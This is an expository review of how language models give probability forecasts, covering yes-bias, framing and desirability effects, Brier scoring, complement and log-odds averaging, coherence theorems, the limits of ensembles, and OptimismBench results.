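# Reducing framing and desirability effects in language model forecasts by prompting and aggregation

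## How language models forecast, what distorts their forecasts, and how forecasts are scored

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that continues whatever text a user gives it. When that text is a question about the future, the continuation can include a probability, such as a 60% chance that a regulator will approve a merger by the end of the year. Organisations increasingly use these probabilities for risk assessment and project planning, according to Cho and Koshiyama (2026), whose paper *OptimismBench* presents a test for optimistic bias in models. But the probabilities depend partly on how the user words the question, and they may be too high for outcomes that people would welcome.

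Retraining a model is expensive, and most users cannot do it. Cheaper remedies change the prompt (the text the model receives) or combine several answers. These remedies all change the forecasts, but it is much less clear that they improve accuracy.

### Asking a model for a probability

A typical forecasting prompt contains the question, some background, the resolution criteria and an instruction to finish with a number. Resolution criteria define in advance what counts as a yes. For the merger, they specify the regulator, the decision and the date. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) used this format to ask twelve models 31 questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their prompt told the model to act as a "superforecaster" (a person with a strong record of accurate forecasts), weigh reasons for and against, consider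 how often similar events had happened before, and give a number between 0 and 100.

Some researchers add news to the prompt. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, supplied 30 relevant articles with each question, some as much as 60 days older than the question. The template in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) inserts summaries of news articles and explains the scoring rule, including the penalty for a confident wrong answer. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave their models only the question. That design measures what a model retained from training, and a remedy that works there may not work when the prompt includes recent news.

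The same prompt can produce a different forecast each time. A model writes its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations, and a small difference early in the reasoning can change the final figure. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely piece, but outputs still vary between identical requests, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

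This variation seems modest in recent forecasting systems. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes five complete runs of one system on 50 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The standard deviation of the five forecasts for a question averaged about 4 percentage points. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which used three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, differences between responses accounted for about 96% of the variance, and differences between repeated forecasts accounted for the rest. The 96% figure somewhat overstates the model's consistency, because the more the responses differ from one another, the smaller the share of variance that comes from repeats. Researchers commonly handle the noise by asking each question several times. Schoenegger and colleagues queried each model three times per question, and Lu five times.

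Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer much more than repeating it does. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presented models with invented decisions in medicine, finance, education and law, and stated either the chance of the good outcome or the matching chance of missing it. The models then advised yes, no or uncertain. In a subset of 32 scenarios with three models, the advice differed in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of one wording and in 34.3% of comparisons between the two wordings. The study tested advice rather than forecasts, and its prompts gave the model the probability. The same design is still right for forecasts, because without the 7.1% baseline nobody could tell how much of the 34.3% the wording had caused.

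### Four distortions in one example

Suppose two firms plan to merge and a regulator has until 31 December to decide. A user can ask "Will the merger be approved?" or "Will it be blocked?" If anything short of approval by that date counts as blocked, the two events are complements, meaning exactly one of them will happen. Coherence, or agreement with the laws of probability, then requires the two answers to sum to 100%. Suppose an undistorted model would answer 60% and 40%. The table gives invented answers under each distortion.

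| Distortion | "Will the merger be approved?" | "Will it be blocked?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Random variation over three plain wordings | 57%, 63%, 59% | 42%, 38%, 44% | 99%, 101%, 103% |
| Yes-bias | 68% | 48% | 116% |
| Framing effect, "the promising merger" | 66% | 34% | 100% |
| Framing effect, "the ill-conceived merger" | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Desirability bias, approval welcome | 68% | 32% | 100% |

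Random variation between wordings has no predictable direction. Replacing "approved" with "cleared" may raise the forecast by three points or lower it by two, and these changes tend to cancel out over many wordings.

Yes-bias, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is a tendency to overrate whichever statement the question contains. Asking whether something will be approved raises the forecast for approval, and asking whether it will be blocked raises the forecast for blocking, so the two forecasts sum to more than 100%. Schoenegger and colleagues reported results consistent with this bias. Their models' forecasts averaged 57%, while 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. But they asked each question in only one direction, so the gap could also have come from a bias toward desirable outcomes or from poor estimates of how often such events happen.

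Models can also be biased towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) converted two-option questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause is valid or void, into yes/no questions. In English, all five models moved towards "no". Four did so even when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" amounts to agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun used models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked for one-word answers, so the result may not carry over to probabilities from current models. It is still a good reason to measure the direction of the bias in each model before correcting it. *FramingQA* (2026) isolates a related effect by keeping the evidence fixed and varying whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one. The models' answers about the same fact change with the option named.

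A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change of wording that leaves the facts the same. Calling the merger "promising" or "ill-conceived" reveals the asker's opinion but gives the model no information about the regulator. In one experiment, Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence to a scenario about a startup, saying either that the founder had ten years of experience in the industry or that the founder had never run a startup. The estimates moved a lot, as they should have, because the two sentences gave different facts about the founder's experience, and a forecaster who ignored that evidence would do worse. The two wordings in Zhang and colleagues' study are a cleaner case of framing because each logically implies the other.

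Desirability bias is a tendency to rate an outcome as more likely because it is welcome, however the question is worded. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of experiments on people, distinguishes this bias from overoptimism, with which it is often confused. Overoptimism means only that someone rates a desired outcome above its actual chance, which may result from poor information, a gambler's belief that a losing streak must end, or a habit of giving high numbers on probability scales for any event. Desirability bias means that the desire itself raises the estimate. A correlation between preferences and predictions is not enough to establish it. In the 1932 American election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win, but what voters knew about the candidates may have shaped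 both their preferences and their predictions, and some voters may have come to prefer the candidate who seemed likely to win.

Krizan and Windschitl therefore included only experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was. In a classic design, the participant draws from a pack containing a known share of marked cards, and a marked card wins money in one condition and loses it in another. When people had to predict yes or no whether they would draw a marked card, the odds of predicting one were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable, across twelve samples. When they stated a probability or a degree of confidence, the average effect was close to zero (a standardised difference of 0.01, where 0.2 counts as small). In five experiments on less artificial events, such as contests between other people, the average effect was 0.20, but the results varied widely.

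Forecasting prompts ask for a stated probability, and people showed little or no wishful thinking when asked for one. The popular belief in wishful thinking is therefore weak grounds for expecting it in models. One plausible reason for the null result with cards is that participants could work out the probability from the pack. Cho and Koshiyama found something similar in models. When a scenario stated the base rate (how often such an event happens), every model reported it, and their answers were skewed only when they had to estimate the probability.

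An experimenter would test the merger forecast for desirability bias by changing whether the user gains or loses from approval, without changing the regulator's reasons for its decision. For example, the user might mention owning shares that will rise if the merger is approved, or shares that will fall. Saying that the merger would lower consumer prices would not work, because regulators care about prices, so that detail is evidence about what they will decide.

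Adding the two answers together exposes yes-bias but can miss desirability bias entirely. *OptimismBench* asks separately for the probabilities of success and failure and computes Skew, which is the success estimate minus (100 minus the failure estimate), or the sum of the two estimates minus 100. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive Skew as optimism, but if approval counts as success, the yes-biased model in the table scores +16 and the model with pure desirability bias scores 0. They also separate models that overrate both outcomes from models that overrate success and underrate failure, and they place GPT-5.4-mini in the first group. However, they judge overrating against a midpoint of 50%, and for invented scenarios nobody knows whether 50% is right.

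The remedies address different distortions in the table. A complement average is the mean of the forecast for approval and one minus the forecast for blocking. It cancels a yes-bias that is the same size in both forecasts, but it does not reduce desirability bias. A neutral restatement rewrites the question without evaluative words, expressed hopes or signs of who benefits. Other prompts warn the model about its bias, or tell it to argue against its first answer before giving a final number. A paraphrase ensemble averages one model's forecasts over several wordings of the same question. Another method combines forecasts from several models, whose errors may differ. Recalibration corrects raw forecasts with a fixed formula fitted on past questions.

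### Scoring forecasts

Judging any of these remedies takes resolved questions, that is, questions whose outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

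The score rewards honest forecasts. If the merger's true chance of approval is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.40, even though both favour approval. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the same two scores to distinguish two forecasters.

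A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, divides the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calculating calibration error involves sorting forecasts into groups of similar probability, squaring the gap between each group's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, and averaging the squares, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The discrimination term, called "resolution" in the literature (unrelated to resolution criteria), measures how far the groups' outcome rates spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the question set. If a share b of the events happens,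 uncertainty equals b(1 − b), which is largest when outcomes split evenly.

Li and colleagues published the components of the Brier score for Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the calibration error was 0.012, discrimination 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. On questions that resolved by the end of 2024, the score was worse, at 0.207, even though discrimination was better, at 0.048. The later score was better partly because Opus was better calibrated, but mainly because the later questions had more lopsided outcomes, which made them easier to score well on.

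For this reason, a Brier score means little without the base rate. A forecaster who knows only that a share b of the events happens, and gives b as every answer, scores b(1 − b), as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, despite knowing nothing about any particular event. Li and colleagues found that their four Claude models, with no news supplied, beat this strategy by only 0.024 to 0.033 on the later questions. Even a small improvement over the base rate can reflect real skill, however. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the second group perfectly but knows only the base rate for the first scores about 0.125, against about 0.149 for using the base rates alone. Paleka and colleagues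 recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

### Moving forecasts without improving them

Consistency is easy to achieve. When Zhang and colleagues included both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt, the rate at which advice changed between their two wordings fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the variation from repeating a prompt. They caution that stable advice can still be bad. Similarly, a model that forecasts 50% for every question is coherent and unaffected by framing, but its forecasts are useless.

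A subtler problem is a remedy that lowers every forecast. Suppose the question "Will it be approved?" is asked about each of five mergers, and the remedy cuts each forecast by 10 percentage points. The cut moves four of the five forecasts closer to the outcome if regulators approve only merger A, but only one if they approve all but E.

| Merger | Forecast before → after | Outcome, case 1 | Squared error, case 1 | Outcome, case 2 | Squared error, case 2 |
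|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 → 0.70 | 1 | 0.04 → 0.09 | 1 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| B | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 1 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| C | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 1 | 0.16 → 0.25 |
| D | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 → 0.16 | 1 | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| E | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 → 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.26 → 0.19 | | 0.14 → 0.19 |

The same cut improves the score by 0.07 when most of the mergers fail and worsens it by 0.05 when most succeed. It doesn't change the order of the forecasts in either case, so discrimination stays the same and only calibration changes. In general, lowering every forecast by d changes the Brier score by d² − 2d × (average forecast − share of events that happened). A 10-point cut therefore helps only if the forecasts are more than 5 points too high on average. The forecasts that Schoenegger and colleagues collected were about 12 points too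 high, so a 10-point cut would have improved their score by roughly 0.014 without any better understanding of the individual questions.

Braun's legal questions show the same dependence in real data. With the neutral wording, Llama-3.3-70B made only 9 false "yes" judgements (about 2%) on one task, and a wording that pushed it towards "no" lowered its accuracy. On another task, Mistral-Small-24B made 40 (48%) with the neutral wording, and the push towards "no" raised its accuracy.

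A remedy's effect on the Brier score depends on the direction of the question as well as on the events. If the user in case 1 had asked of each merger "Will it be blocked?" and received the coherent answers 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the Brier score before any remedy would still be 0.26. But four of the five mergers would now count as a yes, and the same 10-point cut would raise the score to 0.35. A researcher who tests a remedy only on questions that mostly resolve no could therefore mistake a downward shift in the forecasts for an improvement in skill. Scoring each question in both directions and reporting discrimination alongside the Brier score would distinguish the two.

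## Theory: what averaging over wordings and models can correct

Simple algebra can show, without an experiment, which errors cancel when a user averages several answers, which errors remain, and how quickly the benefit of adding more answers shrinks.

### A model with two biases

Suppose a language model's probability for an event A is an unbiased forecast plus two errors:

report for A = t + a + vd

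Here t is the forecast without bias, a is the yes-bias and d is the desirability bias. v is +1 for a welcome event and −1 for an unwelcome one, so desirability bias raises forecasts of welcome events by the same amount as it lowers forecasts of unwelcome ones.

Now ask about the complement. The unbiased forecast is 1 − t. The yes-bias adds a again, but the desirability term changes sign, because the complement of a welcome event is unwelcome:

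report for not-A = (1 − t) + a − vd

The two reports sum to 1 + 2a, so half of the excess over 1 estimates the yes-bias. d cancels out of the sum, as it does in Cho and Koshiyama's Skew.

The complement average is therefore

½[(t + a + vd) + 1 − (1 − t + a − vd)] = t + vd

The yes-bias cancels and the desirability bias stays.

This example uses t = 0.50, a = 0.10 and d = 0.08, and two unrelated questions. One asks whether a ceasefire will hold until June, a welcome outcome, and the other asks whether a factory will close by June, an unwelcome one. The excess Brier loss in the table is (forecast − t)², which is the avoidable part of the expected score if t is the true chance.

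| | Ceasefire holds (welcome) | Factory closes (unwelcome) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report for the event | 0.68 | 0.52 | |
| Report for its complement | 0.52 | 0.68 | |
| Complement average | 0.58 | 0.42 | |
| Excess Brier loss, direct report | 0.0324 | 0.0004 | 0.0164 |
| Excess Brier loss, complement average | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

Averaging improves the ceasefire forecast but makes the factory forecast worse. The direct report on the factory was nearly right by luck, because yes-bias had pushed it up by 10 points and desirability bias had pushed it down by 8. Averaging removes the yes-bias but leaves the desirability bias. The mean excess loss over both questions still falls, from 0.0164 to 0.0064.

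That net gain depends on the mix of questions. If a share w of the questions ask about welcome events, the mean excess loss of the direct reports is a² + d² + 2ad(2w − 1), and the complement average changes it to d². With the biases above, averaging increases the mean loss when w is below ½ − a/(4d), or about 19%. A list of questions about wars, defaults and disease outbreaks could easily fall below that. For a model biased towards "no", like the ones Braun tested, a is negative, and averaging can increase the mean loss when most of the events are welcome.

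Arithmetic on the same two answers cannot remove the desirability bias. Reports of 0.68 and 0.52 fit a model with t = 0.50 and d = 0.08 as well as one with t = 0.58 and no desirability bias. Reversing the user's stake, as in the merger example, can distinguish these models. The answers to one question under the two stakes differ by 2d, and their mean is t + a. Averaging all four answers, over both stakes and both directions, gives t. But this only works when the desirability comes from the user's stake. For example, a question about a cancer cure cannot be rewritten to make success bad news without changing something else too.

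### Where the additive model fails

Adding biases to a probability can give a number outside the range from 0 to 1. With t = 0.95 and the same a and d, the report for a welcome event would be 1.13. Either the biases shrink near the ends of the scale or the model cuts the report off at 1. In the second case, the two reports are 1 and 0.07, and the complement average is 0.965, which is neither t nor t + vd.

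The yes-bias may also differ between the two questions, since the complement often needs a negation or a less familiar verb. If the bias is a₁ for the event and a₂ for the complement, the complement average is t + vd + (a₁ − a₂)/2. For example, if a₁ is +0.06, a₂ is −0.06 and there is no desirability bias, the two reports sum to exactly 1 even though both are 6 points off.

The two questions are often not true complements. Suppose "blocked" requires a formal prohibition, and there is a 10% chance that the merging firms withdraw their application first. Unbiased answers should then sum to 90%, and the complement average overstates the chance of approval by 5 points, half of the missing 10%. To guard against this, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a second model call to reject any pair in which one question's resolution criteria did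 not negate the other's.

The additive model also leaves out random error. Paleka and colleagues describe a simple kind of noise using an imagined forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports the share of runs in which the event occurs. The variance of this report is T(1 − T)/n, where T is the true chance, so the noise is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They set n at 400 as a tolerance, not as an estimate for any real model, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points at 50% and 1.1 points at 5%. By that standard, answers of 50% and 59% to a question and its complement are still within the noise, so one such pair is not enough to infer a yes-bias of 4.5 points.

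Recovering t can make a forecast worse if t is wrong. If the true chance is 60% and a model with t = 0.50 has a yes-bias of 10 points, its direct report of 60% matches the true chance. The complement average recovers t, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01.

Averaging the two wordings also has a benefit unrelated to yes-bias. When asked whether the factory will stay open, the model may consider a new contract that it overlooked when asked whether the factory would close. The average then combines two estimates of the same chance that draw on different information.

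### What averaging two forecasts guarantees

Let x and y be two forecasts of the same event, m their mean and o the outcome (1 or 0). Then

(m − o)² = ½[(x − o)² + (y − o)²] − ¼(x − y)²

The proof substitutes u = x − o and w = y − o. The left side is ¼(u + w)², because m − o is the mean of u and w. Since x − y equals u − w, the right side is ½(u² + w²) − ¼(u − w)². This expands to ¼u² + ½uw + ¼w², which equals ¼(u + w)².

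So the squared error of the average equals the average of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared disagreement. This last term is the gain from averaging. It cannot be negative, so the average never scores worse than the expected score of picking one of the two forecasts at random. The gain doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so a user can compute it as soon as both answers are in. For the ceasefire, x is 0.68 and y is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, so the disagreement is 20 points and the gain is 0.01. If the two answers differ by 4 points, the gain is only 0.0004, which hardly justifies the second query.

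The identity also holds for any number of forecasts. The squared error of their mean equals the average of their squared errors minus their average squared distance from the mean. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this form to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for unequal weights. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a forecasting system, makes essentially the same argument for repeated forecasts of one question.

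Beating a random pick is a weak test, however. On a single question, the average always scores worse than the better of two different forecasts, because the outcome is at one end of the scale and the average lies between the two forecasts. Over many questions, it can beat both forecasters. Let Bₓ and Bᵧ be their Brier scores, with Bₓ the better (lower) one, and let D be their mean squared disagreement. The average beats both when D exceeds 2(Bᵧ − Bₓ). If the scores are 0.16 and 0.20, D must exceed 0.08, a typical disagreement of about 28 points. Real pairs often don't meet this condition. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the plain average of two models' forecasts did at least as well as both models in 66% of 1,121 pairs. In the other third, one of the two models did better alone, but a user would have had to know which one to choose.

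The same thing happens in the worked example. Measured from t, the direct report on the ceasefire is 18 points too high and the report implied by the complement (0.48) is 2 points too low. Their average is 8 points too high, which is better than the direct report but worse than the implied one. Averaging two forecasts of one event beats the better forecast in expectation only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller, and in this example it is nine times the smaller.

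### Averaging on the log-odds scale

An alternative is to convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those, and convert the result back to a probability. In log-odds, 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 90%.

Paleka and colleagues derived a log-odds pool for a question and its negation from a betting argument. Let f be the report for the event and g the report for its complement. Treat both as prices set by an automated market maker that rewards a trader for moving a price towards the truth, by the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one. If f and g do not sum to 1, a trader can profit whatever happens by moving the two prices to p and 1 − p for a suitable p. The trader's profit is

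- 2 ln p − ln f − ln(1 − g) if the event happens
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) − ln g if it does not

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal. Solving for p gives

p = √(f(1 − g)) / [√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)]

which is the mean of f and 1 − g on the log-odds scale. For the ceasefire, with f = 0.68 and g = 0.52, p is 0.583, against 0.580 for the complement average. The guaranteed profit is 0.042, about four times the 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues start to count a pair as inconsistent. Their formula for several paraphrases of one question is also the mean of the log-odds.

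Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the pooled forecast equals the mean penalty of f and 1 − g minus half the guaranteed profit, whichever outcome occurs. The log-odds pool thus has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score that the plain average has under the Brier score.

The guarantee for one score does not carry over to the other. Suppose the reports are 99.9% for the event and 50% for its complement. The log-odds pool gives 96.9%. If the event then fails to happen, the squared error is 0.94, while a random choice between the two forecasts would have averaged 0.62. One extreme answer dominates a log-odds pool, which helps when the model has good grounds for near-certainty but can cause large errors otherwise. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds, so Peng and colleagues adopt the convention that a single 0 or 1 decides the result and a pool containing both returns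 0.5.

The right scale for averaging depends partly on the shape of the bias. Suppose the yes-bias adds a constant to the log-odds, which keeps every report between 0 and 1. With t = 0.95 and a shift of 1, the model's reports are 98.1% for the event and 12.5% for its complement. The log-odds pool recovers 95% exactly, while the complement average gives 92.8%. Near 50% the two methods hardly differ. Neither method removes desirability bias, because a constant shift towards welcome events remains after averaging on either scale, for the same reason as before.

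### Moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones

The complement average is the simplest case of an older result about sets of related forecasts. The report for an event, f, and the report for its complement, g, can be plotted as the point (f, g). Coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The point on the line nearest to (f, g) is (m, 1 − m), where m is the complement average. Replacing (f, g) with (m, 1 − m) reduces the total squared error over the two questions by ½(f + g − 1)², whichever outcome occurs. For the ceasefire, the reduction is 0.02.

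Bruno de Finetti studied the general case in work published in 1974. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) recounts that he gave coherence two senses. In the first, no combination of bets at the forecaster's prices guarantees the forecaster a loss. In the second, no other set of forecasts has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. The guaranteed profit of Paleka and colleagues corresponds to the first sense, and the complement average corresponds to the second.

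*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved the theorem for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other continuous score that rewards honesty. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) showed that the result holds under a condition weaker than continuity.

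For squared error, the proof is mostly geometric. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are 0s and 1s, and the coherent forecasts are the mixtures of those points. These mixtures form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let F be an incoherent forecast, which lies outside the region, and let G be the nearest point in the region. The angle at G between F and any outcome point is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from G towards that outcome would lead to a point in the region closer to F. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from F to the outcome is then at least the squared distance from G to the outcome plus the squared distance from F to G. Replacing F with G therefore reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance between them, whichever outcome occurs.

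Predd and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two events, the first of which implies the second. For example, the first could be approval of a merger by June and the second its approval by December. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to June and 0.55 to December is incoherent, because a merger approved by June is also approved by December. The table shows the total squared error for these forecasts, for the coherent pair that Predd and colleagues compare with them, and for the nearest coherent pair.

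| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 (incoherent) | 0.60 and 0.90 (coherent) | 0.75 and 0.75 (nearest coherent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by June | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Approval between June and December | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No approval by December | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent pairs beat the incoherent pair in every row, but neither is better than the other in every row. Coherence rules out certain kinds of error, but it doesn't show which forecast is best.

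Researchers first used the idea to combine human judgements. In 2006, Osherson and Vardi proposed replacing a group's conflicting numbers with the coherent set that changes them least, according to the blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017). *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) addresses experts who also leave some questions unanswered.

The theorem guarantees a lower total error across the questions, but not a lower error on each one. In the factory example, the direct report moves from 0.52 to 0.42 and gets worse, while the report for the complement moves from 0.68 to 0.58 and gets better. The total excess loss over the pair falls from 0.0328 to 0.0128. But the user asked whether the factory would close, and may not care about the score on a complement that a program generated. A test that scores only the original questions can therefore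 show worse accuracy without contradicting the theorem. For example, the log-odds repair that Paleka and colleagues built into their ArbitrageForecaster raised the Brier score. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, warn that moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set can degrade accuracy. In their test, it removed every inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 2.8%, compared with 6.6% from averaging ten runs of the same question.

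### The limit set by shared error

Now let M forecasts of the same event come from different wordings, repeated runs or different models. Measure each error from the true chance. Suppose the errors have mean b and variance s² over the question set, and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M², so the expected excess squared error of the average is

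b² + s²(1 + (M − 1)r)/M

This is the equal-variance case of a decomposition from 1996 by Ueda and Nakano, which *DICE* (2021) sets out for groups of neural networks. A rearrangement makes the consequence plainer:

b² + rs² + (1 − r)s²/M

Only the last term shrinks as M grows. The first two are the shared error, which no amount of averaging removes.

For M = 12 and r = 0.7, the fraction is (1 + 11 × 0.7)/12 = 0.725, so averaging twelve forecasts leaves 72.5% of the variance. Averaging infinitely many would leave 70%. The twelve forecasts reduce variance only as much as 12/8.7, or about 1.4, independent forecasts would. An r of 0.7 is in a realistic range, judging by *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 for three models. The table gives the remaining share of variance for other combinations of M and r.

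| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 80% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 76% | 92% |
| 12 | 8% | 27% | 72.5% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

At r = 0.7 the first two additional forecasts achieve two thirds of everything that averaging can achieve.

Removing the mean bias b can reduce error more than averaging does. Suppose b = 0.12, roughly the overestimate in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasts, and s = 0.15. A single forecast then has an expected excess error of 0.0369. Averaging twelve forecasts lowers this to 0.0307, and averaging more cannot lower it below 0.0302. Recalibration tries to remove b, which would lower the error of a single forecast to 0.0225.

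In the additive model, the two biases enter different terms of this formula. Suppose half of the questions ask about welcome events and half about unwelcome ones. The yes-bias a is part of b because it is the same on every question. The desirability bias averages to zero over the set, but on any one question it pushes every wording the same way, so it is part of the shared variance rs². A paraphrase ensemble that always asks in the same direction reduces neither bias. Averaging a hundred paraphrases of the ceasefire and factory questions would still give 0.68 and 0.52. Averaging in the reversed question cancels the yes-bias, which enters once as +a and once as −a. Recalibration can also reduce a, but it can't correct the desirability bias if its only input is the raw probability, which doesn't show whether the event is welcome.

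Combining models reduces desirability bias only if the models are biased in different directions, and evidence from a related task is discouraging. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) estimate quantities that people can only guess at, and measured errors on a logarithmic scale. In their main experiment, every model's average error was positive. The group's bias was therefore the average of the individual biases and did not shrink as they added models.

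Combining thirty answers from the same model reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, while answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. The thirty answers were independent of one another once the question was fixed, but they didn't help much because the model's typical answer to the question was wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that taking a median or dropping outliers does not remove this shared error, because it remains under any rule whose output rises by c when every input rises by c. These were fairly small models estimating magnitudes, and the size of the effect may be quite different for event probabilities. The same shortfall appears outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that an ensemble of 28 disease-forecasting models would have improved accuracy by 97% had the models been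 unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, compared with an actual improvement of 34%.

Published values of r can overstate how much models share their mistakes. Researchers cannot observe the true chance of an event, and if they compute each error as forecast minus outcome, the errors of all forecasts on a question include the same luck in how it turned out. Suppose two unbiased models have s = 0.15 and independent errors around the true chances, on questions where the variance of the outcome around its true chance averages 0.15. Their errors measured against outcomes would still have a correlation of 0.87.

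The amount of error that averaging can remove, (1 − r)s², is the same under both definitions of error. If the forecasts have the same mean bias, this amount equals half the mean squared difference between two of them, so a user can estimate it before any question resolves. If the models' forecasts typically differ by 15 points, averaging can lower the Brier score by at most about 0.011, however many models the user adds. If they typically differ by 5 points, the limit is about 0.001.

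## Experiments on invented scenarios: measuring the bias and warning the model about it

The algebra shows which biases averaging can cancel, but not how large those biases are in real models. Researchers have tried to measure them with invented scenarios, which let them change one detail and hold the rest fixed. But an invented student or startup has no real outcome, so researchers can't score the forecasts.

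### What OptimismBench found

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas: academic study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one of them, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. In response to separate prompts, the models estimated the probability that the student would pass and the probability that the student would not. The scenarios are meant to be ambiguous enough that a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%. Each of 16 models from eight providers answered every question five or ten times.

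The models were told to estimate each probability regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad, so any bias in the results occurred despite that instruction.

Average Skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. The highest was +16.6, for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The two negative scores were −7.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −5.1 for its Claude Opus 4.6. All 16 scores differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals, but including them would change no score by more than 1.3 points.

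As a control, the models also answered 15 questions that stated the probability or made it easy to compute, such as the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards or of getting money from an investor who funds 10% of applicants. The average offset on these questions was 0.00, so the models can report a probability correctly when it is given or easy to compute. The control doesn't distinguish a yes-bias from a desirability bias in the other answers, because both would disappear when the prompt contains the answer.

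Skew depended more on the model than on the topic. Differences between models accounted for 35% of the variance, differences between scenarios for 24%, and differences between the six areas for less than 4%. Much of the difference between models seems to come from post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw and post-trained versions of eleven models. Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. A user who corrects for this bias should therefore measure it again after switching models or installing a new version.

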